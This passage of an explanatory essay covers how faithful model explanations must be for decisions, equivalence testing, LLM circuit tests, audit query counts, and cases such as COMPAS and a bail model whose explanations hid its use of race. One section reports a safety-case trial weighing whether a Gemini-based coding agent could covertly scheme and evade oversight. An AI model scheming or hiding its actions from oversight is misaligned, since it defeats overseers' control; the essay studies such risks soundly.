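- A surrogate may be slightly wrong on every case. This may be fine for setting interest rates but can put borderline applicants on the wrong side of a cut-off.
- It may be right except for a few outliers. This is good enough for estimating the overall approval rate, but bad for the outliers if they receive its reasons for their refusal.
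- It may be accurate only on the cases its users care about. This is fine until somebody applies it to a new region or a recession.
- It may be wrong about individuals but right on average because its errors cancel. An auditor checking parity can accept this, but a rejected applicant can't.

Elgin goes further, arguing that leaving out detail can improve understanding. Chemists relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas with a simple equation that ignores the attraction between molecules. They could make it as precise as they like by adding terms, but they keep the simple version, partly because readers would take the extra terms to be important. This is a good argument against demanding more fidelity than a decision needs. If the 42-term formula for the stroke models is accurate enough for the decision, a 128-term formula would only be harder to read.

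The tolerance rule gives a way to calculate when a difference is negligible, which Elgin doesn't offer, for decisions that depend on a single number. A claim about which inputs a model relies on may have no natural limit or error multiplier, so reviewers have to judge whether its inaccuracies could change their decision.

### What the decision-maker doesn't understand

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, applies Elgin's ideas to safety engineering. He worries that teams increasingly produce safety documents, some with the help of AI, that look coherent but nobody properly understands. He proposes adding an Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is sufficient for a decision, and a Personal Understanding Statement, which records what a particular person involved in the decision does and doesn't understand.

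*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week trial of this approach. The team imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. They hoped to reuse a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals).

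Even if Google's safety case had been good enough for its own decision, it would not have been good enough for RobotCorp's. Barrett and colleagues took Google's threshold for severe harm to be more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Google's argument also relied on its internal oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model.

Barrett and colleagues then looked for simplifications in the case that might be true enough. They tested four:

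- An AI's ability to hide its actions is equivalent to a human's.
- Oversight works as well on an AI as it does on people.
- Three components fully describe an AI's awareness of its situation.
- An AI that lacks both stealth and this awareness can't cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four simplifications qualified as a felicitous falsehood. The team had already replaced one and found too little evidence for the other three. It recorded those three as objections that the safety case had to answer. The exercise still made the team say why each simplification was supposed to be harmless.

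The Personal Understanding Statement includes a register of gaps in the decision-maker's understanding. For each item, the decision-maker answers two questions: "Do I grasp this?" and "Does my decision depend on grasping it?" Entries from the RobotCorp trial include:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal architecture of Gemini 2.5 | Its role only | No | Record the gap and take no action |
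| Claimed performance of the oversight controls | Its role only | Yes | Resolve the gap, rely on somebody else's understanding for stated reasons, or don't decide |
| Full range of ways the agent might misbehave | Partial | Yes | Rely on measures that limit the harm whatever the misbehaviour |

In the credit audit, the auditor can use the tolerance rule to answer the second question. If the tree disagrees with the model on 1% of applications, the auditor doesn't need to know which 100 they are, because the gap would stay within the limit whichever ones they were. At 5%, the decision depends on which 500 they are, so the auditor has to find out more or withhold approval.

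Without a calculation like this, the second question can be very hard, because someone who barely understands an oversight control may misjudge whether the decision depends on it. Bloomfield cites a bias in which people think they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. Barrett and colleagues devised tests to expose such gaps. In one, an expert changes part of the safety case, and the decision-maker must predict the consequences. In another, the decision-maker looks for an error that an expert has planted.

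The trial provides little evidence that the method leads to better decisions, because the company was fictional and nobody has taken these tests yet. But within the trial, the method did change RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence. The second decision can tolerate much larger gaps in understanding, because a mistake would waste money without putting anyone near an unsafe robot.

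### The case for fixed cut-offs

A simpler policy would be to accept any surrogate with an agreement rate or R-squared above a fixed figure, such as 0.90 or 0.95. Buyers and regulators could then compare suppliers on the same scale, and nobody would have to estimate L, B or k. The policy would also be harder to manipulate, because a lender that helps to set the tolerance could argue for a generous limit or a low estimate of the harm from a mistake, but it couldn't negotiate a cut-off that applies to everyone.

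Drug regulators also used fixed margins for simplicity. In the 1990s, the FDA generally allowed antibiotic trials a margin of 20 percentage points if the better drug worked in 70% to 79% of patients, and smaller margins for more effective drugs. In a 1997 guideline, European regulators proposed ten points for all response rates, but warned that a smaller margin might be necessary when more than 90% of patients responded.

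Meeting a cut-off of 0.95 does not show that an explanation is accurate enough for a particular decision. The credit tree meets it, and is accurate enough to check the overall approval rate but not the parity gap. The choice of metric also matters, because one of the surrogates described earlier matched every decision but would fail the same cut-off on R-squared.

A fixed number can also look more rigorous than it is. RobotCorp's safety case had to show that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues listed the open objection that nobody had derived this target.

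A regulator could get most of the benefits of both approaches by fixing the inputs to the rule for each type of decision. The EMA already works partly this way, telling researchers to follow its recommended margins for the diseases that have them. For lending audits, a regulator could set the limit on the parity gap, the formula for k and the method for calculating the sampling allowance. Every lender would then face the same rule, but a lender whose tree showed a gap of 0.08 would have to supply a closer match than one whose tree showed 0.04. Lenders could still publish their overall agreement rates for comparison, but auditors wouldn't use those rates to approve a model.

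## Testing that an explanation is within the tolerance

Once the auditor of the credit model knows how much disagreement the decision can tolerate, they need evidence that the tree disagrees with the model by less than that. The statistical test most people learn first is the wrong test for showing this.

### Why "no significant difference" proves nothing

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. The tester rejects this assumption only if results at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than a set share of the time, usually 5%, if it were true.

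Suppose the tree approves 56% of the smaller group, and the auditor checks whether the model does too by running it on three members of the group. The model refuses all three. If it did approve 56%, this would still happen 0.44³ = 8.5% of the time, so the difference isn't significant. Three approvals wouldn't be significant either, so with a sample of three the tree passes the test whatever the model does.

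A sample of 20 is not much better. If the model approves only 46% of the group, ten points fewer than the tree, the test will detect the difference only about 11% of the time. A lender could therefore make an inaccurate tree more likely to pass by testing it on fewer applicants.

Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, that researchers often mistakenly conclude that an effect is absent because their result was not significant. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes such a result as an absence of evidence for a difference, which is not evidence that there is none. With enough queries, an ordinary significance test will also flag a difference too small to matter to an auditor, such as a tenth of a point.

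### Two one-sided tests

Drug regulators met this problem when companies had to show that two formulations of a drug deliver about the same amount to the body. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) set out the usual solution, which is to reverse the null hypothesis. The tester assumes the difference is too large and tries to show otherwise.

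In the credit example, let the difference be the tree's parity gap minus the model's, as estimated from a sample. The auditor has decided from the limit on the gap that an error of up to 0.02 (two percentage points) in either direction is acceptable. There are now two null hypotheses, one that the true difference is 0.02 or more and one that it is −0.02 or less. The auditor can reject both at the 5% level if

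(0.02 − difference) / standard error > 1.645

(0.02 + difference) / standard error > 1.645

The standard error is the typical amount the estimate would vary from sample to sample. An easier way to run the same test is to compute a 90% confidence interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and check that all of it lies between −0.02 and 0.02. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end. The true difference can't be both too high and too low, so the chance of wrongly passing a tree is still at most 5%.

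The two kinds of test can give any combination of answers:

| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Statistically significant? | Equivalent within ±0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.023 to 0.043 | No | No |
| 0.005 | 0.004 | −0.002 to 0.012 | No | Yes |
| 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.023 to 0.037 | Yes | No |

In the first row, the tree's gap is almost certainly a little wrong, but the error is small enough to accept. In the second, the auditor has learned very little and should collect more data. An ordinary test would have passed the second tree and failed the first. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* makes the same point about laboratory methods, that noisy samples make the ordinary test easier to pass but not Schuirmann's. With a margin of 0.02, no tree can pass Schuirmann's test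 if the standard error is above about 0.012, even if the sample shows no difference.

The Power Approach in Schuirmann's title was an earlier attempt to fix the ordinary test. The tester still looks for a significant difference, but a pass counts only if the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered. This rules out tiny samples, but collecting more data can still turn a pass into a fail. With a standard error of 0.007, the study is just precise enough to qualify, and a difference of 0.01 passes because it isn't significant. If the auditor then collects more data, finds the same difference and brings the standard error down to 0.004, the tree fails. Schuirmann's procedure correctly fails the tree on the smaller study and passes it on the larger one, because only the larger study rules out an error of 0.02.

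The number of queries the auditor needs depends on how often the tree and the model disagree. If they disagree on 5% of each group and the tree's gap is exactly right, the auditor needs about 2,100 queries per group for the tree to have an 80% chance of passing. That is slightly more than the 2,000 applications the smaller group submitted. If they disagree on only 2% of each group, about 860 queries per group would be enough.

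An auditor who only wants to clear the lender can drop one of the two tests. If the tree's gap is 0.08 and the limit is 0.10, the auditor only needs to rule out that the model's gap is larger than the tree's by 0.02 or more, and can ignore whether it is much smaller. A non-inferiority trial does the same for a new drug, testing only whether it is worse than the existing treatment by a set margin. The single test takes about 620 queries per group instead of 860, but it doesn't show that the tree is a faithful account of the gap.

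### Counting disagreements

When the tolerance is a disagreement rate d, such as the 1% worked out for the tree with a gap of 0.04, the test is simpler and doesn't rely on approximations. The null hypothesis is that d is 1% or more. If d were exactly 1%, the chance that the tree and the model agree on all n random applications would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So if they agree on 299 random applications, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that d is below 1%.

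The auditor can allow for some disagreements by testing more applications:

| Disagreements allowed | Inputs needed | Chance of passing if d is really 0.5% | Chance of passing if d is really 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | Over 99% |

Each of the four tests passes a tree with d = 1% at most 5% of the time, but the larger tests are more likely to pass a good tree. A tree with half the permitted disagreement will usually fail the 299-input test.

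When the auditor allows no disagreements, the number of inputs needed is roughly 3 divided by the tolerance. A 5% tolerance requires 59 inputs. The 0.25% tolerance that applied when the smaller group was 5% of applicants requires about 1,200. The original credit tree, with its 5% disagreement, has practically no chance of passing at a 1% tolerance.

The auditor must choose a row of the table before starting. If the auditor instead began with 299 inputs, continued to 473 if one disagreement turned up, and so on, a tree with d = 1% would have six chances to pass by 1,049 inputs and would pass about 13% of the time.

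### Groups, inputs and late margins

The test needs 299 inputs from every group that matters to the decision. A random 299 applications would include about 60 from the smaller group, and even with no disagreements among them, that group's disagreement rate could be as high as 4.9%. Sampling each group separately takes 598 queries, while a random sample would need about 1,500 to include 299 from the smaller group. If the tree passes in both groups, d is below 1% in each, so its parity gap is off by less than two points, whether or not the errors cancel.

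If the tree has to pass in every group, testing several groups doesn't require a stricter standard for each. Suppose the tree is bad in one group. It can be wrongly approved only if it passes in that group, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other groups it has to pass in.

Requiring a tree to pass in every group makes it more likely that an accurate tree will fail. A tree with only 0.1% disagreement has a 74% chance of passing the 299-input test in one group, but a 5% chance of passing in all ten groups. If the auditor uses 1,049 inputs per group and allows five disagreements, the chance of passing in all ten rises to about 99%. An auditor with many groups should therefore plan to use the larger test.

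A stricter standard is necessary when someone can test many explanations and needs only one to pass. If a lender builds 20 trees that each disagree with the model on 1% of applications, and tests each on a separate set of 299 inputs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass and can be submitted. The auditor can prevent this by testing the submitted tree on inputs the lender hasn't seen. These inputs also shouldn't include cases used to build the tree, since it will usually match the model better on those.

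The calculation also requires a random sample of applicants. An auditor looking for errors has good reason to query applicants near the cut-off, where the tree and the model are most likely to differ. The disagreement rate among these applicants is a poor guide to the rate among all applicants, and finding no disagreements among 299 easy cases is even weaker evidence. The auditor can test both applicants near the cut-off and a random sample, as long as only the random sample goes into the calculation. The result applies only to the population that the sample came from.

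The last danger is choosing the margin after seeing the results, since any set of data passes if the margin is wide enough. The second row of the table of differences is uninformative, but its interval, from −0.023 to 0.043, would pass at ±0.045. The EMA's advice to fix margins in advance therefore applies here too, and Liu and Yang did so in their stroke-model audit. When nobody has fixed a margin, the tester should publish the interval. A reader who can accept an error of 0.05 may then use the tree, while one who needs 0.02 can see that the tree has not been shown to meet that limit.

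### Six circuits on trial

Researchers who study circuits in language models have also turned to formal tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two came from small models that a program had compiled from known instructions, so the correct circuit was certain. Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

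- The circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about Mary and John.
- A circuit, also in GPT-2 small, that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.
- An "induction" circuit in a two-layer model, which continues a phrase that appeared earlier. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it should produce "ley".
- A circuit in a four-layer model that predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a piece of Python code.

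One of their tests is called an equivalence test, but it works the opposite way round from Schuirmann's. For each input, Shi and colleagues compare the circuit's score on the task with the whole model's. In the Mary and John task, the score is how strongly the network favours "Mary" over "John". The null hypothesis is

|P(circuit scores higher than model) − 1/2| < 0.1

Shi and colleagues assume that the circuit beats the model between 40% and 60% of the time, and they reject the circuit only if the data contradict this. Passing therefore means only that the data didn't show a problem, which is the same flaw as in an ordinary significance test. By their formula, a circuit that lost to the model every time would still pass if it were tested on six inputs or fewer. They acknowledge that they didn't study how often their test misses a real difference.

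The test also compares the wrong thing for an auditor. Suppose the model favours "Mary" by 3 points on every sentence. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 6 points on half the sentences and "John" by 1 point on the rest passes because it scores higher than the model exactly half the time, even though it gives the wrong name in the other half. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 2.99 points on every sentence fails because it never scores higher. Even a perfect copy would fail if the formula were applied literally, because it would tie with the model on every input. For this reason, Shi and colleagues did not run the test on the two compiled circuits and counted them as equivalent by design.

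None of the four circuits from trained models passed. The induction circuit outscored its model on 3% of inputs, the circuit for years on 7%, the Python circuit on 10% and the Mary and John circuit on 24%. (The description of the tick marks in one of the paper's captions would reverse these results, but the text and the percentages are clear.) Because equivalence was the null hypothesis, these failures are much better evidence than passes would have been. They show that the circuits usually do worse than the full models, but not how much worse or how often a circuit gives a different answer, so we can't tell from them whether any circuit is good enough for a particular use.

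Two further tests have the same problem with passes. In one, researchers remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the model still carries information about how well the full model does on each input. The null hypothesis is that it doesn't. Of the four circuits, only the induction circuit passed, yet its measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimal places as for two circuits that failed. It may have passed because the data were too noisy or because the dataset, with just 40 passages of text, was too small.

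The other test checks for unnecessary connections, starting from the assumption that each connection matters. Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% level by the number of connections tested. This standard correction reduces false alarms, but here it also makes the test easier to pass. Some circuits still failed, and the researchers could remove about half the connections from the circuit that handles years without making it less faithful.

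Shi and colleagues also compare each circuit with 100 random ones. Here the null hypothesis is unfavourable to the circuit, because it assumes that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. To pass, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The Mary and John circuit and the circuit for years passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that the researchers found something real, but a circuit can be more faithful than nearly every random circuit and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

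The main test would be easy to reverse. If the null hypothesis were that the win rate lies outside 40% to 60%, a circuit with a true win rate of 50% would have an 80% chance of passing with about 215 inputs. Replacing the win rate with a count of how often the circuit and the model choose the same word would be even better. The table of disagreements above would then apply directly.

More recent work has made some progress on this. A reader with a margin in mind could compare it with the estimates of sampling variation in the 2026 study of data-driven circuit discovery.

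### Proving that two models are identical

Sampling always leaves some chance of error, but an auditor who has the full structure of both surrogate and model can sometimes prove that they agree on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* explains that this is easy for two decision trees. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs, such as incomes below $5,000 and ages above 30. The auditor compares every leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other to see whether their boxes overlap. If two overlapping leaves give different decisions, any applicant in the overlap is a counterexample. If no such pair exists, the trees agree on every input. A surrogate with eight leaves and a model with 1,000 would need only 8,000 checks.

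Most lenders that use trees use an ensemble, in which many trees vote. The decision then depends on which leaf an applicant reaches in each tree. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, a number with 91 digits. Many combinations are impossible, such as those that require an income both below $5,000 and above $10,000. Even so, Vidal and Schiffer proved that deciding whether a single tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known method can guarantee an answer in a reasonable time as the ensemble grows.

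NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and general-purpose solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. The survey describes a method that uses a solver to shrink an ensemble without changing any of its decisions. The solver searches for an input on which the small and large versions disagree, the method adjusts the small version to remove the disagreement, and the process repeats until no such input exists. Researchers have also made the search easier by requiring agreement only on plausible inputs. An auditor may not need the two versions to agree on a 19-year-old with a 20-year credit history, for example.

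Exact proof means a tolerance of zero, though, which a three-question tree will almost never meet. For the credit audit, the counterexamples are more useful than the verdict because they show which kinds of applicant the tree gets wrong. A random sample may contain too few disagreements to show this.

### When applicants check their own explanations

A rejected applicant who receives a local explanation can't test it alone, but many applicants could test their explanations together by pooling them with their decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many applicants this would take.

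A local explanation here is a simple rule together with the region of inputs where it is supposed to hold. For example, the rule might be that the model refuses everyone with more than two recent inquiries, and the region might be applicants with short credit histories and low incomes. An explanation is bad if its rule gives a different decision from the model on more than a chosen share, γ, of the region. The applicants want to estimate what share of all the explanations are bad.

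To check one explanation, they need other people who fall in its region. If λ is the share of the population covered by the smallest region, then among n random people only about nλ will be in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer, for any method of checking, there are a model and a set of explanations that will mislead it at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of people on the order of

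1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the permitted relative error in γ, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the share of bad explanations. If the smallest region covers one applicant in 1,000 and both γ and ε₁ are 0.1, the second term alone is ten million. This figure is rough because the formula leaves out constants and smaller factors, but a group of rejected applicants is unlikely to be that large.

An explanation's region can cover far fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong on at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−m) of the data, where m is the number of inputs. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 inputs and about one in a billion with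 20. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of images to have the same problem, because a heatmap that fits one photograph gives little information about any other natural photograph. Explanations for tabular data with few inputs can cover much larger regions, and applicants may be able to check those.

These results assume that people can't choose the inputs. An auditor who can query the model could draw 299 realistic applicants from a single explanation's region and use the exact test, however rare such applicants are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that someone with more access to the model must check the explanations. They also warn that passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation that fits its region can still mislead in other ways.

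Explanations can sometimes reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decision ever depends on one input, such as a home postcode. Without explanations, the auditor can take random applications, change the postcode and nothing else, and check whether the decision changes, as described earlier. If at least 1% of these changes would alter the decision, 299 of them are enough to reveal the dependence with 95% confidence.

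Suppose the model is linear and each decision comes with a counterfactual, the closest input that would have received the other decision. A single query is then enough to test whether the model uses the postcode, because the counterfactual changes every feature that has a non-zero weight. If the postcode stays the same, the model ignores it. Other explanations help less, and rules that describe a region where the decision stays the same may, in the worst case, give the auditor no information beyond the decision itself. The saving in queries also depends on the supplier answering truthfully, which an auditor may not be able to assume.

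### How many queries recent audits needed

Two studies from 2026 give a better idea of how much work this testing takes. In *Audit Me If You Can*, described earlier, a surrogate needed 500 to 750 queries before its estimate of a group difference became accurate. The researchers therefore trained two surrogates, both of which had to match the classifier's answers so far to within 0.01. They pushed one towards the largest possible group difference and the other towards the smallest. The true difference should lie between the two estimates, and the next queries go to the inputs on which the surrogates disagree most.

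For a classifier of toxic comments, this method took 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02, while sampling at random within each group took 5,956. For GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, this method took 340 queries and random sampling within groups took 1,748.

These savings are large, but an auditor can't conclude from an average error of 0.02 that the error in one audit is below 0.02. The researchers could measure their error because they knew the true value, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The true difference for GPT-4.1 mini was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be nearly as large as the difference. The range between the two surrogates contained the true value more than 95% of the time for the toxic comments but less often for GPT-4.1 mini, probably because the surrogates were much smaller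 models of a different design. The paper advises against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases.

The paper also recommends reporting a range rather than a pass or fail, and suggests finding a company in breach only if the whole range lies above the legal limit. Likewise, an auditor should clear a company only if the whole range lies below the limit. If the limit falls inside the range, the auditor can't yet decide.

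In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the value of extra queries with the value of access to a model's internal layers. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different parity gaps, then trained auditing networks to estimate the gaps. When the auditing network was reasonably large, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because a parity gap depends only on the classifier's decisions. The classifiers had five inputs and the data were artificial, so the exact figures may not apply to a real lender.

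In a second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditing network given only the decisions detected these false answers no better than chance, however many queries it had. It did better when given the model's raw scores and internal layers.

Every query-based test described here has a serious weakness. A lender could answer the auditor's queries with the tree instead of the model, and the auditor would find no disagreements whether it tested 299 applications or 299,000. The auditor needs some evidence that the system answering the queries is the one making the decisions, which it could get, for example, by checking the answers against letters that real applicants received.

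| Method | Null hypothesis | What passing shows | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | There is no difference | Nothing by itself | Any amount, and less data makes passing easier | Rewards small, noisy samples |
| Two one-sided tests | The error is at least as large as the margin | The error is within the margin in both directions | About 860 queries per group for a margin of ±0.02 and 2% disagreement | Anyone can pass by choosing the margin late |
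| One-sided (non-inferiority) test | The model's gap exceeds the tree's by the margin or more | The model's gap isn't larger than the tree's by the margin | About 620 queries per group in the same case | Ignores errors in the other direction |
| Exact test for disagreement | d is 1% or more | d is below 1% in the population sampled | 299 inputs per group with no disagreements, or 1,049 with five | Doesn't show which cases differ |
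| Shi and colleagues' equivalence test | The circuit outscores the model 40% to 60% of the time | The data didn't contradict this | No minimum, and any circuit passes with six inputs | Compares scores instead of answers |
| Comparison with random circuits | The circuit beats at most 90% of random ones | The circuit is more faithful than most random ones | 100 random circuits | Sets no limit on the circuit's error |
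| Exact equivalence | None, because it is a proof | Surrogate and model agree on every input | The full structure of both, but no sample | NP-hard for a tree against an ensemble |
| Pooled check of local explanations | None, because it is an estimate | Few explanations fail in their own regions, if the estimate is low | Grows roughly as 1/λ | Infeasible when regions are tiny |
| Range from two opposed surrogates | None, because it is a range | The group difference probably lies below the limit, if the whole range does | 144 to 340 queries for an average error of 0.02 | No guarantee when the surrogates differ greatly from the model |

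## Cases in which reviewers were misled

An explanation can mislead reviewers by misdescribing the model, which is a failure of fidelity. Reviewers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation, which is a failure of use. Testing an explanation against the model can catch only failures of fidelity.

### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sells it, keeps the formula secret, so outsiders have had to approximate it by fitting their own models to the scores. The best-known model comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, in 2016. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold before trial.

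ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, fitted to data on 6,172 defendants, that predicts whether COMPAS gave a person a medium or high score rather than a low one. The inputs were race, sex, age band (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Being Black added 0.477 to the log-odds of a medium or high score.

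ProPublica gave no agreement rate or R-squared for the regression. Its only measure of fit was the Akaike information criterion (6,192), which statisticians use to compare regressions. That value implies that the regression gave the category COMPAS actually chose a typical probability of about 61%. A guess based only on the fact that slightly under half of defendants get a higher score would give it about 50%. The regression therefore imitated COMPAS only roughly, partly because COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use that aren't public.

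Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that ProPublica's regression also misstated the role of age. They looked for people with no criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. From about 100 such people, they estimated that the raw score for general reoffending falls by 0.056 a year until about age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. On this estimate, age alone puts a 25-year-old about 0.9 points above a 45-year-old, but the regression puts both in the same age band.

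The regression can make race look more important than it is because it treats the median Black defendant, who was 27, and the median white defendant, who was 33, as the same age. In the formula that Rudin and colleagues fitted, that six-year gap accounts for about 0.3 points, and the regression's coefficient for race can include some of that difference.

ProPublica concluded from the regression that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score, and told readers in its main article that criminal history, age and gender didn't explain the disparity. Even if the regression were right, the 45% would not apply to everyone. Among men aged 25 to 45 who face a felony charge, have no prior offences and don't reoffend, the regression predicts a higher score for 18% of white men and 26% of Black men, which is the 45% difference. For otherwise identical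 men with five prior offences, the figures are 45% and 57%, so the Black men are only 26% more likely to get a higher score.

Northpointe called the regression misspecified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the regression was meant to check whether race was associated with higher scores once other factors were equal, not to predict who would reoffend. It added that the racial gap in scores remained even after accounting for later offending. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the regression predicted crime poorly, but it doesn't address the later objection about age, because two people in the same 20-year age band may differ in age by many years.

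The evidence that race matters little is also weaker than it looks. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of age's contribution from the COMPAS score, then tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race to a linear model reduced the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562, and adding it to more flexible models helped about as little. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

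But a small improvement in average error can hide a sizeable effect, just as a high R-squared can. If the whole improvement came from a constant shift for Black defendants, who made up about half of ProPublica's sample, that shift would be about 0.2 points, not much less than the 0.3 points for the six-year age difference. Such a shift wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race, because it could come from the questions about work or drug use. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses could be verified only by the designers of COMPAS.

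The approximation of COMPAS was also flawed. It first suggested that scores depended only weakly on criminal history, but it counted criminal charges, and Northpointe told the researchers that COMPAS counts arrests. Their reply, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), repeated the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer relationship.

ProPublica's best-known finding doesn't depend on any of this. ProPublica also compared the actual scores of 7,214 defendants with what they did over the next two years:

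| COMPAS's error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, among people who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |

These error rates come directly from counts of COMPAS's own scores, so a mistake about age bands can't affect them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on these error rates.

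Researchers still dispute what the error rates mean. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. This rule also wrongly flags Black defendants more often than white defendants, by about ten percentage points, because Black defendants in the data are younger on average. In their abstract, they call the rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, which overstates the result, because the gap for COMPAS is about 21 points in ProPublica's figures. They also cite a simple model using age and prior offences that does match COMPAS on this measure. So the error rates are unequal, but that doesn't establish that COMPAS uses race.

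ProPublica could have caught the problem with age by refitting the regression with age in years and checking whether the coefficient for race changed much. It had the data to do so. Rudin and colleagues say they could find the flaw only because ProPublica published that data and its code. To settle whether COMPAS depends on race, reviewers would need the formula, or at least the ability to change one answer and see the new score.

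A reader who relied on Northpointe's own description would also have misunderstood how age affects the score. The company's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which the score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. When Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the scores didn't fit this equation, the company replied that the guide was informal and not a technical document.

### A biased bail model with a respectable explanation

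In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how explanations affect a release decision. They asked 47 law students with at least some familiarity with bail which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use or ignore. The students most wanted a model to ignore race and gender, and to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. They asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself, which was simple enough to read, or one of three explanations of it:

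| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation using race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation using jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the difference between 9.1% (one student in 11) and 88% (probably eight in nine) is much too large to be chance. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that mentioning jail terms and missed court dates won extra trust. Leaving out race and gender won the students' trust, and their written reasons fit this.

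All three explanations would pass a cut-off of 95% agreement with the model's decisions, but all three misstated which inputs the model used, and two hid its use of race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect agreement wouldn't show which inputs the model uses, because the explanation can use different inputs that always rise and fall with the model's. They had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of the students who saw the two explanations without race and gender still trusted the model.

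Someone able to query the model could have caught the problem by changing only a defendant's race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested a less direct method with the other six students, who could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, which is encouraging, but with so few people the true rate of trust could be anywhere from below 1% to about 64%.

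### Accurate details that mislead

The explanations in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) contained no false statements. The model in this study predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and that everybody else will pass.

Participants recruited online judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. After Correll and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check, 83 participants remained, with 27 or 28 in each group.

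An agreement rate does not apply here, because the participants saw nothing that imitated the model. The details they saw were correct but almost useless for judging fairness, and some encouraged wrong guesses. The profiles listed grades and test scores, which the model does not use, and the similar candidates were shown with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. A participant could therefore see that a Black man had passed without learning that the model had predicted he would fail.

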